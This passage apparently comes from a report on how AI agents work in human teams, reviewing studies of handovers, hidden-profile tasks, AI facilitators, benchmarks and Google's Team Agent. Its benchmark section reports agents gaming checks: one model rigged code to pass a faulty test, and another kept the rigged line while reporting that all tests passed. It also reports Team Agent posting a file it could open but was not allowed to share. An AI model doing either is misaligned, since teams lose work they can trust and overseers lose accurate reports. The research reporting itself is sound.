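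Lindley and colleagues base the argument on earlier research on teamwork, studies of two research teams, and their own experience. The first team analysed biological data and kept a shared collection of notes, specifications and earlier work for people and agents to use. Before writing code, an agent asked the team structured questions, and once three members gave three different answers to the same one. Answering together brought such disagreements into the open, but much of the discussion never reached the agent's records. When members passed work on, the files usually showed what someone had done but not why.

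The second team, which did machine learning research, relied on regular meetings. Between meetings, members could interpret a shared goal differently, and they often didn't notice until the next meeting. Agents made this worse by increasing the amount of code and analysis that nobody fully understood. In the authors' own group, agents consulted written goals first, but the group often didn't update those goals as its thinking changed. The group also had 186 meeting transcripts, which made it hard to tell what an agent was relying on.

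Teamwork can be described as a cycle in which members build a common understanding, act on it, diverge in their understanding and rebuild it. Members don't have to agree about everything, and some differences are useful. Rebuilding matters most before an action that would be hard to reverse or that others will rely on. Handovers are a clear example, because the newcomer has to act on work whose history they may not know.

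This argument is plausible, but Lindley and colleagues say they have not yet tried their framework in practice. The case studies were also small and were analysed with the help of AI tools. Keeping records current takes time, so they recommend saving the reasons people will need later rather than every conversation.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) examines whether agents working without people coordinate through a shared store of notes when nobody tells them to. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 valid trials, while a Google model never did. In the main study, the models differed mostly in whether they wrote to the store, but whether they checked it again after their partner had written also mattered. A shared record is therefore of little use if team members don't add to it or check it for changes.

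Du and colleagues tested what new agents can inherit from a previous team. Without inherited rules, new agents produced software that passed 25.4 per cent of the checks on its behaviour. The pass rate rose to 34.6 per cent when they had the earlier team's working rules as text, and to 41.2 per cent when software also applied those rules. Written rules can therefore stay useful after all of a team's members are replaced. But these rules covered procedure, such as who must review a change before it goes in, so Maya couldn't learn from rules like these why Tom chose one rent figure over another.

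### An example of a handover note

Suppose Tom is going on leave and has to pass his chapter to Maya and the drafting agent. He might write this:

> Chapter 2, Thursday, 4 p.m. From Tom to Maya and the drafting agent. Sections 2.1 and 2.2 are complete. The drafting agent wrote 2.3, and I have not edited it. The chapter now says rents rose by 70 per cent in ten years. My earlier claim that they had doubled came from adverts, which leave out tenants who stay in the same home. Maya and I chose the official figures on Wednesday because the chapter is about what all tenants pay. I checked 2.1 against Tuesday night's table. Nobody has checked 2.2, and the district chart still uses estimates from the yellow cells. Nobody should edit the chart until Maya decides whether Northside stays in it. The drafting agent may shorten 2.3 but must not change any figures. If the data agent updates the table again,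 2.1 will need rechecking before anyone relies on it.

The note has to give the state of each part and who produced it, so that Maya doesn't mistake the agent's draft of 2.3 for text Tom has approved. It also needs the reason for any decision a newcomer might reverse. If it gave only the 70 per cent figure, someone who later found the adverts could reasonably change the figure back to "doubled".

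Tom lists what he has checked and which version of the table he used, because nobody could verify a claim like "the figures are fine". He names the open decision, the person who will make it, and the changes the agent may make in the meantime. In the last line, he says when part of the note will be out of date.

Maya and the agent should each reply with what they will do next. If the agent says it will shorten 2.3 and tidy up the chart, Tom can correct it before he leaves.

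## Pooling what each member knows

Tom can write a useful handover note because he knows what Maya and the drafting agent have missed. In a group decision, members often can't tell which of their facts are new to the others. This makes it hard to solve a hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling the facts each holds alone. Psychologists have given such tasks to groups of people since the 1980s, and researchers now also give them to groups of language models and to groups of people with an AI facilitator.

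### An invented example with three districts

Suppose again that Maya, Tom and their two agents must choose a district for a case study. All four know the first five facts below, and each also knows one fact that nobody else does. Each fact in a district's favour adds a point to its score, and each fact against it subtracts one.

| Fact | Who knows it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Northside has rent records going back 20 years | All four | Northside +1 |
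| Northside has many types of housing | All four | Northside +1 |
| Northside has an active tenants' group | All four | Northside +1 |
| Eastside has many private tenants | All four | Eastside +1 |
| Riverside is close to the office | All four | Riverside +1 |
| Northside's council refuses interviews | Maya | Northside −1 |
| Eastside's council welcomes interviews | Tom | Eastside +1 |
| Half of Northside's records are out of date | Data agent | Northside −1 |
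| A university has just surveyed Eastside's tenants | Drafting agent | Eastside +1 |

Each member adds up the six facts they know:

| | Northside | Eastside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tom | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Data agent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Drafting agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All nine facts together | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the team votes before talking, Northside wins four votes to none, although Eastside is better by two points. Everyone has added up correctly. Averaging the four members' scores doesn't help, because Northside still leads by 2.5 to 1.5. The unanimous vote may do harm, because it looks like strong evidence for Northside and gives the team a reason to skip the discussion.

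Now suppose Maya mentions that Northside's council refuses interviews. Northside no longer leads for the other three, but Maya already knew this, so she still prefers it. If Tom then says that Eastside's council welcomes interviews, both agents prefer Eastside, while Maya and Tom each see a tie. Someone must share a third private fact before all four prefer Eastside. So a discussion can bring out half of the private facts and still leave the team divided.

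In real decisions, facts rarely have equal weight, and Maya might reasonably think the council's refusal alone rules out Northside. Researchers usually design these tasks so that no single private fact determines the answer.

### Groups of language models and groups of people

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, assembled 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and selected 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts, and at most 20 per cent of the time with only their own share. Groups of three or four agents, which were not told that their facts differed, then took turns discussing each task and voted.

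Across 15 models, 30.1 per cent of the agents' votes after discussion were correct. When a single agent had all the facts from the start, the figure was 80.7 per cent. The best model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.1 per cent in groups and 98.1 per cent with all the facts. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

For three of the tasks, the researchers also recruited 24 groups of four people, who talked in a text chat for 15 minutes. The table shows the share of individual members who chose correctly.

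| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 chose better than people when it had all the information, but it was worse at reaching the right choice through discussion. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap between the first and last columns for people, but only about three-tenths for GPT-4.1. The comparison covers only three tasks and one model from 2025. The people could also earn money for a correct and unanimous choice, while instructions limited the agents to one or two sentences per message, which may have discouraged them from listing facts.

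#### What the models failed to do

The agents could use one another's facts once they had them. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in the first round, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Without this requirement, the agents mostly discussed what everybody already knew, agreed early, and did not ask what the others might know. In the clinic scenarios described earlier, by contrast, agents often had the facts and still booked the wrong day.

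More discussion did not reliably help. On the three tasks that people also did, GPT-4.1 agents scored 23.3 per cent after 15 rounds but 13.3 per cent after 20. Telling the agents that members had different information brought the figure to 36.7 per cent, and asking them to share everything brought it to 46.7 per cent. Larger groups generally gained less from discussion. It added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, although the researchers had only five tasks for each size above four.

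A short procedure worked much better. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the same 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 agents reached 80 per cent, and two Gemini models reached 73 and 74 per cent. Maya's team could copy this in a few minutes. In the invented example, the first round would probably bring out most of the private facts because each member has only one, but real colleagues know hundreds of things about a district and have to guess which ones matter.

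The researchers also tried telling one agent in a group of four to disagree with the rest. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. A dissenter can stop a group from settling on an answer too early, but it can also disrupt a group that was already sharing information well.

### AI facilitators in groups of people

A facilitator manages a discussion and leaves the decision to others. In two experiments, a language model facilitated groups of real people who chatted by text. In both, the model's only information about the options came from what people wrote, so it could not simply tell them the answer.

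Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Scored like the districts above, the best city had 6 points and the runner-up 2, but every member's own facts favoured the runner-up. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message at the start that encouraged everyone to share. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth person or GPT-4o. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to track pros and cons. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and replied when someone addressed it.

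In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose a candidate for a professorship. All members could see the same four ratings of each candidate, and each member could see two more that the others couldn't. The right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

The facilitator, GPT-5, checked for new messages every ten seconds and scored how much each of three actions would help, from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, and arguing for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It took the highest-scoring action only if it scored above 70. In some groups the facilitator wrote to everyone, in others it wrote to each member privately, and a third set of groups had no facilitator.

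The two experiments give different answers on whether people shared more and whether they chose better.

| Study | Help | Information shared | Groups that chose the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | None | Baseline | 31% |
| | One message | 1.3 more facts (not significant) | 21% |
| | Human facilitator | 0.4 more facts (not significant) | 30% |
| | GPT-4o | 2.9 more facts | 23% |
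| Córdova and colleagues | None | 1.7 private facts | 32.6% |
| | GPT-5, writing privately | 1.9 private facts (not significant) | 56.5% |
| | GPT-5, writing to everyone | 2.3 private facts | 56.5% |

The studies used different measures. Alsobay and colleagues counted how many of the 30 facts came up and took the majority's choice as the decision. Córdova and colleagues counted only private facts about the right candidate and required all three members to vote for that candidate.

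#### More facts without better decisions

GPT-4o increased information sharing mainly by getting contributions from people who would otherwise have added nothing. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the groups it helped, compared with 39 per cent of groups without help. It addressed someone by name in about two-thirds of its messages, while human facilitators did so in a quarter of theirs. Some participants liked this, but others felt singled out.

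Decisions did not improve, and the differences between the four percentages could easily be due to chance. To find out why the groups did no better, Alsobay and colleagues added up the facts mentioned in each one. On those facts, the best city was ahead in 63 per cent of the groups with GPT-4o and 60 per cent of the groups without help. The extra facts therefore hardly changed how often the best city was ahead, and many groups chose another city even when it was.

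Groups' choices were also more closely related to facts about the runner-up than to facts about the best city. Everyone had initially preferred the runner-up, and that preference may have continued to affect how they judged new facts, though the experiment could not confirm this.

#### Better decisions without many more facts

In the hiring experiment, both versions of the facilitator raised the share of correct decisions by about 24 percentage points. Increased sharing can't fully explain this, because the private version produced the gain without significantly increasing the sharing of private facts.

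Some of the gain may have come from more agreement among members. Groups with a facilitator sent about 60 per cent more messages agreeing with a choice, and their votes were more often unanimous. A correct decision required a unanimous vote, so a group could improve its result by persuading one last member. Córdova and colleagues counted how many members of each group had heard enough by the end to see that the right candidate was ahead. Among groups with at most one such member, 21 per cent chose correctly without facilitation, 45 per cent with private facilitation and 43 per cent with group facilitation.

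Members' starting positions probably mattered too. In the hiring task, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so one person in every group started out favouring the right one. In the city task, nobody started out favouring the right answer, which is closer to the invented example. Helping a group reach agreement is more useful when somebody already has the right answer. But the experiments also differed in models, group sizes and rules for when to speak, and nobody has tested these differences separately.

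Participants in the hiring experiment preferred the facilitator that wrote to everyone, and rated it significantly higher on seven of eight questions. Some who received private messages disliked that their teammates were reading something else. So Maya and Tom would probably do better with one facilitator in the shared chat than with a separate one each.

Each team in these experiments had several real people, but the agent was not a peer because it held no facts of its own and had no product to edit. The team members were strangers who met once. Maya's data agent would differ because it could prompt others to share while also holding facts they needed.

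### Supportive and contrarian agents

An agent's manner can affect whether people speak. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into 572 three-member groups, in which none, one or two of the members were agents. Each group chatted by text for ten minutes about one of three tasks: ranking items for survival in the cold, deciding whom a self-driving car should protect, or inventing a film plot. Some agents were told to be supportive, by encouraging people and building consensus. Others were told to be contrarian, by questioning assumptions and challenging any emerging agreement.

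The agents took part as group members. Each one read the chat about every 25 seconds and had an even chance of writing a message each time. Nobody told the participants that a teammate might be an AI, and they correctly identified only 30.8 per cent of the agents. They also mistook 27.6 per cent of their human teammates for AI, so they could barely tell the two apart.

Contrarian agents reduced psychological safety, which is how safe members feel taking risks, raising problems and asking for help. It was 0.67 standard deviations lower with one contrarian agent than in all-human groups, and 0.88 lower with two. Supportive agents did not significantly change it. Independent raters scored the quality of discussion in groups of two people and one agent 0.59 standard deviations higher than in all-human groups if the agent was supportive, and 0.86 lower if it was contrarian.

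After correcting for multiple comparisons, Yan and colleagues found no remaining effect on satisfaction with the team. A survey that measures only whether people enjoyed working together could therefore miss a loss of safety.

The agents mostly made no difference to performance, which the researchers measured by having each person do the task alone before and after the chat. The exceptions were in the survival task, where people with one contrarian agent improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups, and people with two supportive agents improved by 0.62 more. So a contrarian agent could make a discussion less comfortable and still help people reach a better ranking. The model may also have known the experts' ranking already, since the exercise is popular.

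Maya and Tom know which of their colleagues are agents, so they might take an agent's constant criticism less personally. The experiment can't settle this, because none of its groups knew which members were agents. Still, the result suggests caution about making an agent a permanent critic. The facilitator in the hiring experiment argued against a choice only when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly, and groups with the facilitator rated their discussions, including mutual respect, about the same as groups without one. No study has compared the two approaches directly.

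### Separating teamwork from ability

When a team with an AI agent fails, the agent may have worked poorly with its teammates or may have been unable to do the task. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which separates these explanations by running each of its 240 tasks in three versions.

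One task is to work out who caused a car crash. In the first version, the model works alone and has every clue. In the second, the clues are spread over a team whose members cooperate, which shows whether the model can work in a team when nothing goes wrong. In the third, a teammate who holds a key clue becomes upset and goes quiet, and the model has to notice and bring that colleague back into the discussion. The third version counts towards a model's score only if the model solved the first, so a low score reflects how it behaves in a team. Every leading model named the right driver in the second version, but across the models tested, only 20 per cent of runs succeeded in the third.

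The difficult teammate follows a script with fixed lines. Other language models label each message from the model being tested, for example as complying or challenging, and the label determines the teammate's next line. Every model therefore faces the same problem, which would be hard to arrange with live colleagues. But no one on the team is human, since the other members are also language models. A real colleague might explain why they were upset, or stay upset however well the model responded. Wu and colleagues also say researchers still have to test whether a high score predicts how much a model adds to other teams.

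They tested 18 models. The best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 76.6 out of 100 at its default setting and 82.2 when it reasoned for longer. Models with nearly the same general ability differed by up to 11 points, so a buyer can't judge an agent's teamwork from its score on ordinary tests.

#### Asking for a missing fact

In the information-sharing tasks, a teammate holds the deciding fact but doesn't realise it matters. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88 per cent of these tasks, while seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 30 per cent.

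The leading models' result looks much better than the 30.1 per cent that Li and colleagues found in groups, and some of the tasks come from their collection. Newer models are probably better at asking, but the benchmark also leaves out tasks that a model can't solve alone, and its scripted teammate supplies the missing fact once the model asks properly. In Li and colleagues' groups, several agents had to volunteer facts without knowing that anyone lacked them.

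When models failed to get the missing fact, they usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Maya could help such an agent by telling it who is likely to know what.

#### Giving way in a conflict

In the conflict tasks, a model has to divide resources with a teammate so that the split has the highest combined value for both sides. In one, two groups of campers share food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the best split, worth 39 points. The teammate threatened to walk away, and Claude accepted a split worth 37.

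This was typical. The leading models found the best split every time alone, in 84 per cent of runs with a cooperative teammate, and in only 14 per cent with a pushy one. They nearly always asked about the teammate's needs, but still accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81 per cent of runs. Longer reasoning made them give way slightly more often.

The deals that leading models reached under pressure were still worth 95 per cent of the best possible total on average, so the loss was smaller than the low pass rate suggests. A colleague might sensibly give up two points to keep a team together. Some of these tasks came from negotiations between 13 pairs of real people, and only one pair found the best split, although those people were bargaining for themselves. Giving way matters more when the dispute is about a fact. If Tom wrongly insisted that rents had doubled, an agent that conceded to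 avoid conflict would leave a false sentence in the report.

#### Taking over flawed work

In another set of tasks, the model being tested takes over work from a weaker model that has cheated or written a false record. A good teammate would check the work, repair it and tell the others. The leading models passed 81 per cent of these tests, compared with 97 per cent when they started the same tasks themselves.

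Most failures involved code. The leading models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those the cheat was still in the final program. In one case, Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had added a line that gave a wrong answer for one input so that the program would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 took over and recognised that the test was wrong, but kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the faulty test fail.

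Showing the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed helped with one kind of cheating much more than another. When the earlier model had edited a test, the edit remained in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17. When it had written code to suit a faulty test, that code remained in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22. A list of changes may be enough for Maya's agent to restore a table that someone has altered. It is less likely to get the agent to remove a calculation that someone wrote to produce the expected total, so Maya should ask it to redo the calculation from the original data.

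## Adding an agent to an existing work team

The teammates in the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark are scripted and have no shared history. A real team usually has unwritten habits. Suppose Maya wants to add the data agent to the charity's advice team, six people who help tenants and have shared a chat for years. They know things the agent won't know on its first day, such as which spreadsheet is out of date, when a complaint is a joke, and what not to tell the director until it is certain.

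The most detailed evidence on adding an agent to an existing team comes from the Google study mentioned earlier. Google developers placed a system called Team Agent in more than 20 teams of researchers, product staff and technical support staff. It sent more than 11,000 responses over five months. In June and July 2026, Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

### How Team Agent worked

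Team Agent had its own account, so a team could add it to a chat, shared document or code repository as it would add a colleague. Each team had a separate copy with its own memory and could give it custom instructions. A team administrator chose which folders, documents and bug lists the agent could open by default, and members could share more files with it.

People could tag the agent to ask for something, but it also acted without being asked. It filed bug reports about problems raised in discussions, scheduled meetings, turned brainstorming into documents and sent people private messages. It meets all four conditions for a peer, although its teams had no single shared product.

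The developers gave teams several ways to restrict the agent. Every member signed a consent form before the agent joined. A team could list the people with whom the agent was allowed to start a conversation, and anyone could add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug report to stop the agent from reading it. A team could also remove the agent from a chat or withdraw its access to a file. The developers prevented the agent from sharing in group conversations anything people had told it privately.

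### Customs nobody had written down

Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. It quoted old or speculative notes as if they were settled, and often reported differences between versions of a document as contradictions. One morning, developers in one team arrived to a string of notifications about comments it had left overnight, saying that various things were wrong or needed updating. The developers had to stop their own work to check the comments.

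Newer systems still struggle with this kind of material. *SlackBench* (2026) tests agents on simulated workspaces with chats, documents, code and decisions that change over time. Of 33 systems, the best was right about 80 per cent of the time, and most scored below 66 per cent. These are overall scores, so they don't show how often an agent mistakes an old document for a current one.

The agent also misread what people were doing when they talked. It wrote up informal brainstorming as documents that, according to one participant, nobody opened. When colleagues were adding points of view to a lively discussion, it mistook the discussion for a disagreement and offered to arrange a meeting. Someone then had to decline a meeting that neither they nor their colleague had wanted.

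The same kind of intervention sometimes worked well. One participant was glad when the agent suggested a meeting after a long exchange of messages. Another praised it for nudging two people into a side thread when they were dominating a 1,500-person channel. Qadri and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the agent could detect that a conversation was long or that two people were writing most of it, but not whether the conversation was useful.

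### Disagreement over how to treat it

Team members also disagreed over the word "teammate". One team gave its agent a name and female pronouns, and a member trusted it more because it was sociable. Another participant disliked the agent's emojis and jokes and wanted something impersonal, and a manager wanted no praise from it.

People disagreed most about the agent's private messages on teammates' behaviour. An engineering lead told the agent in a team-wide channel to stop talking, and it replied privately that, as a team member, it would prefer to get such feedback in private. The lead was impressed and showed the message to the group, and a colleague concluded that the agent had feelings. Another participant was alarmed when the agent privately objected to the tone of a sarcastic joke.

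People also disagreed about whether an agent should criticise anyone's work. Some thought only a manager should give feedback. Others wanted an agent that would challenge them, as a good programme manager does, and one participant was pleased when the agent messaged them about work that had drifted from the team's plan. A team can enable an agent to object, but its objections will achieve little if the people who receive them think an agent shouldn't criticise their work.

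### Initiative before trust

Team Agent could do almost everything from its first day, whereas a new employee usually starts with easy tasks and gets harder ones after doing those well. One participant complained that the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." After the agent made early mistakes, one person learned not to trust it and began to ignore it, while another felt they had to watch everything it did.

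Some teams set their own limits on how they used the agent. One treated it as a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's chat, where members could correct its mistakes. Another used it only in contained settings where a failure would do little harm.

Trust is harder to build gradually with an agent than with a person, because the agent's abilities are less even. One participant said the agent found a bug in a way no person would have tried, but also filled documents with mistaken diagnoses. Skilful debugging by a new colleague would suggest good judgment in other work, but participants could not assume this of the agent. A team would probably do better to decide how much initiative to give the agent separately for each kind of task.

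People's patience also depended on how the agent was introduced. Those who saw it as their own team's experiment tended to forgive its failures, while one person who felt it had been "thrust upon us" disliked most of what it did unasked. Qadri and colleagues conclude that imposing an agent makes people less willing to use it. But a bad experience may also lead people to remember having less say in the decision.

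### Effects on coordination

One participant compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. An administrator decided which files the agent could open, but that did not settle whose instructions it should follow when several people gave them.

Correcting the agent was also confusing. When someone told it to respond less often, it agreed, but that person didn't know where in its memory the change was stored. Their colleagues couldn't easily have told whether the correction had lasted. If the agent made a series of wrong edits in a shared document, people couldn't easily separate its changes from everyone else's and undo them, because the software was designed only for human editors.

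The agent's messages also changed what people said to one another. In one team, the agent replied quickly when someone asked for help in the chat. Colleagues then assumed somebody was dealing with the problem and stayed silent, so the person got no help. This is a clear case of process loss, because the agent's reply discouraged people who might have helped. The agent's emoji reactions caused similar confusion, since people used the same symbols to show they had dealt with something.

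Several participants felt watched. One thought they had to be positive all the time in case the agent complained, and another suspected that their team was using the chat less. Some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. That protects privacy but leaves the agent with less of the background it needs to avoid the mistakes that annoyed people.

The agent also helped the team. One engineer had posted a design document in a chat, where it got lost. A month later, a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document. The agent supplied that one, and the lead approved it.

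### What the interviews can support

These incidents show what can go wrong, but not how often. Qadri and colleagues asked each participant to recall a time when the agent helped and a time when it had a negative effect, so stories of failure were certain to appear. They also chose participants with both good and bad opinions of the agent. All 17 belonged to teams that had adopted it, 11 were software engineers, and four had used it for only a week.

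The study did not measure whether any team produced more or better work. The claim that chats became quieter is based on participants' impressions, although analyzing message logs might have tested it. Each team had one agent, so the findings don't show how two agents would behave in the same chat.

All the authors worked for Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and they included the agent's developers. To limit the conflict of interest, separate researchers conducted the interviews and controlled the analysis, and the developers saw only anonymised quotations and final conclusions. The paper reports many failures of the company's own system, which suggests that this separation worked reasonably well. Even so, a company full of engineers who experiment with AI is unusually tolerant of such failures, and the charity's advice team might be less patient.

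### A scripted voice in laboratory teams

An older experiment measured some of what the Google interviews could not. In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues gave 20 teams of three or four people 40 minutes to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests over a video call. An experimenter introduced a voice as an AI assistant, and it gave six clues at fixed times. The clues were recorded, so the voice could not respond to the team. Half the teams heard helpful clues and half unhelpful ones. Within each half, some teams heard a human voice and others a computer-generated one.

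People trusted the helpful assistant far more and thought it more intelligent. The type of voice had no detectable effect on trust, perceived intelligence or the team's progress. This suggests that a developer who wants people to trust an agent should improve its contributions before its personality, although a study with five teams in each condition could easily miss a moderate effect of voice.

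After 30 minutes, teams with helpful clues had reached 1.4 more of the puzzle's seven milestones than the other teams. After 40 minutes, the gap was 1.2 and no longer statistically significant, mainly because results varied more between teams by then. This is weak evidence for Westby and colleagues' suggestion that teams had recovered by learning to ignore the bad clues.

The researchers noticed that some teams became suspicious when they heard a false clue about a step they had already solved. Others took longer to become suspicious, doing so after they had repeatedly tried and failed to use a clue.

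Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, analysed the conversations of what appear to be the same 20 teams. People talked more about an object after the voice mentioned it. They also adopted some of the voice's words. For the main parts of the puzzle, the share of mentions that used its term rose by an average of 6 percentage points. Teams with unhelpful clues picked up its terms for minor items but not for the main parts.

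The voice had these effects even though 77 per cent of participants did not see it as a member of the team. Besides taking time to correct, a mistaken comment from an agent may therefore draw people's attention to the wrong subject, perhaps without their noticing.

In a separate experiment, Riedl and colleagues had people answer customer complaints with ChatGPT, instructed to be either empathic or formal. When participants later talked to a human interviewer without ChatGPT, they still used some of its phrasing. A survey about whether an agent is useful would not detect effects like these.

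### Student teams with the same agent each week

Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), an independent group at the University of California, Irvine, studied student teams that each worked repeatedly with one agent. *Out of sync* followed 17 teams, with data from 48 students, who chatted for about ten minutes a week while solving problems together. The agent joined in without being asked, for example when a group agreed too quickly or a member fell silent. The software limited it to roughly 30 per cent of the turns.

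In nine teams, the agent challenged quick agreement and raised other points of view. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged overlooked contributions, but it could not propose solutions. The researchers analysed four of the sessions.

Students rated the agent as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more. Their trust in AI before the course did not predict their ratings. Google's staff often complained that Team Agent intervened too much, so the limit on turns may explain why these students welcomed more writing. Longer contributions are not necessarily better, and the study did not measure the quality of the teams' solutions.

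Students rated the supportive agent less helpful throughout, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader". Yet teams with this agent rated their own collaboration lower than other teams did at the start and higher at the end. The agent may have gradually helped students include one another, or they may have grown closer by putting up with it together. The teams that found the agent least helpful improved most, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

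Riedl and colleagues found a similar pattern in the puzzle teams. They treated people's use of pronouns such as "we" as a sign of cohesion, and by that measure teams were most cohesive when the voice was both unhelpful and robotic. Both results come from few teams and indirect measures, but they are still a reason to ask separately about the agent and the team, and to ask more than once, because a team can improve while its agent remains unpopular.

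The Irvine study resembles a standing team more than a single laboratory session does, but it still differs from a workplace. The agent kept its role from week to week but had no memory of individual students. The researchers also revised it after the first session, and a technical fault spoiled another session.

### What to settle before the agent joins

The advice team first has to decide what its members are consenting to. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an agent that Borges built and added to group chats with his friends for two months. One friend posted a photograph of her baby and was hurt that Liv did not react. The photograph had also entered a memory store that belonged to one member of the group and that she could not inspect.

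Borges and Gill conclude that agreeing to an agent's presence is different from agreeing to let it process everything in the chat. Their evidence is a builder's own account and written answers from 12 group members, so it can't show how often people confuse the two. The distinction matters even more for the advice team, whose chat contains details about tenants who have never heard of the agent.

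A signed form may not be enough. Everyone in the Google teams had signed one, but a participant who received private messages from the agent did not remember anyone agreeing to them. Maya could ask separately about the agent's presence, its memory and its private messages, and ask again after a week.

The team must also decide what the agent may share. At Google, someone had an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues that it was going well. The agent immediately posted a link to it. It had permission to open the file but not to share it. Maya's colleagues could use a tag like #NoAgent, but they would have to remember to add it every time. Keeping drafts in a folder the agent can't open would be safer.

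Stricter barriers prevent some useful behaviour. Because Team Agent could not use private conversations in the group chat, people couldn't tell it something in confidence and have it act on it discreetly, as a programme manager might.

Other Google incidents suggest further choices:

| Choice | What happened at Google | Possible rule for the advice team |
|---|---|---|
| Which files are current | The agent reported differences between versions as errors | Give the agent one folder that holds only current files |
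| Whom it may involve | It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs | It may tag only the adviser on duty |
| Who directs and corrects it | Several people gave it instructions, and one could not trace a correction | The team leader settles conflicts and keeps a visible list of corrections |
| Who answers requests for help | People took the agent's reaction as a sign that someone was helping | A request stays open until a person accepts it |
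| Where people can talk without it | Staff moved talks about hiring to other chats | Set up a chat without the agent from the start |

The team still has to decide what the agent may do unasked at first, and how it can earn more freedom. Maya could begin by asking it to rebuild last year's table of tenants' complaints, which the team has already checked. The puzzle teams could spot a false clue at once when they had already solved that step, and Maya's team should likewise be able to spot a wrong total in a familiar table. If the agent does well, it could next leave comments on new tables, and later update them itself. Its success with tables would not entitle it to message tenants or to comment on a colleague's tone.

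Qadri and colleagues recommend this kind of gradual release, and several of their participants asked for it. Nobody has yet compared teams that admit an agent in stages with teams that give it full freedom at once.

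## Measuring whether a person defers to an agent

Before Maya lets the agent update the advice team's tables by itself, she might check how often her colleagues accept its changes. Suppose they accepted 90 of the last 100. She can't tell from this number whether the changes were right, or whether anybody looked at them.

Deference means accepting another member's judgment over one's own, or without forming one's own. An adviser defers to an agent by approving its total despite thinking it looks too high, or by approving it without reading it. But people also accept an agent's work for other reasons.

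An adviser who asks the agent to count 300 complaints has delegated the counting, but she has deferred little if she still decides which complaints to include and what the total means. Similarly, the share of text work that people left to their agent in the advertising experiment measures how much they delegated, but not whether they gave up their own view of what makes a good advertisement.

Another adviser may have added up the complaints herself and reached the same total. She agrees with the agent independently, and would have written the same number if the agent had not been on the team.

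Reliance on a better judge is harder to tell apart from deference, because the person sets her own judgment aside in both cases, but for different reasons. If she has checked 50 of the agent's totals against the original files and found that it makes fewer mistakes than she does, she has good reason to accept the next one. Accepting it because the agent sounds sure is deference, even if the total turns out to be correct.

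All these advisers would have the same record of accepted changes. A high acceptance rate may also mean that people have chosen an agent that thinks as they do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 31 of the 95 participants who explained why they preferred one AI adviser mentioned that it matched their own thinking, values or choices.

### The measures and their formulas

Researchers can separate some of these cases if they record what a person thinks before seeing the agent's answer, what the agent answers, and what the person finally decides. They can then calculate three shares:

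- Switch rate = disagreements after which the person adopts the agent's position / all disagreements
- Over-reliance = cases in which the person accepts a wrong contribution from the agent / all cases in which the agent is wrong
- Under-reliance = cases in which the person rejects a correct contribution from the agent / all cases in which the agent is right

The switch rate counts only cases in which the person and the agent initially disagreed, so it excludes independent agreement. Researchers can calculate it without knowing the correct answer, which they need to measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

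When the answer is a number, a person can also move part of the way towards the agent. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose Tom estimates that rents rose by 100 per cent, the agent estimates 70 per cent, and Tom then changes his estimate to 80. His weight of advice is (80 − 100) / (70 − 100), or 0.67, so he moved two-thirds of the way to the agent's estimate. A value of 0 would mean he ignored the agent, and 1 would mean he adopted its estimate.

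The weight of advice is undefined when the person and the agent start with the same number, and it can be extreme when their starting numbers are close. If Tom had begun at 71 and ended at 68, his weight of advice would be 3, although he moved by only three points. A group's average can also mislead, because it is 0.5 both when everyone moves halfway to the agent's figure and when half the members adopt that figure and the other half ignore it.

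### One hundred disagreements

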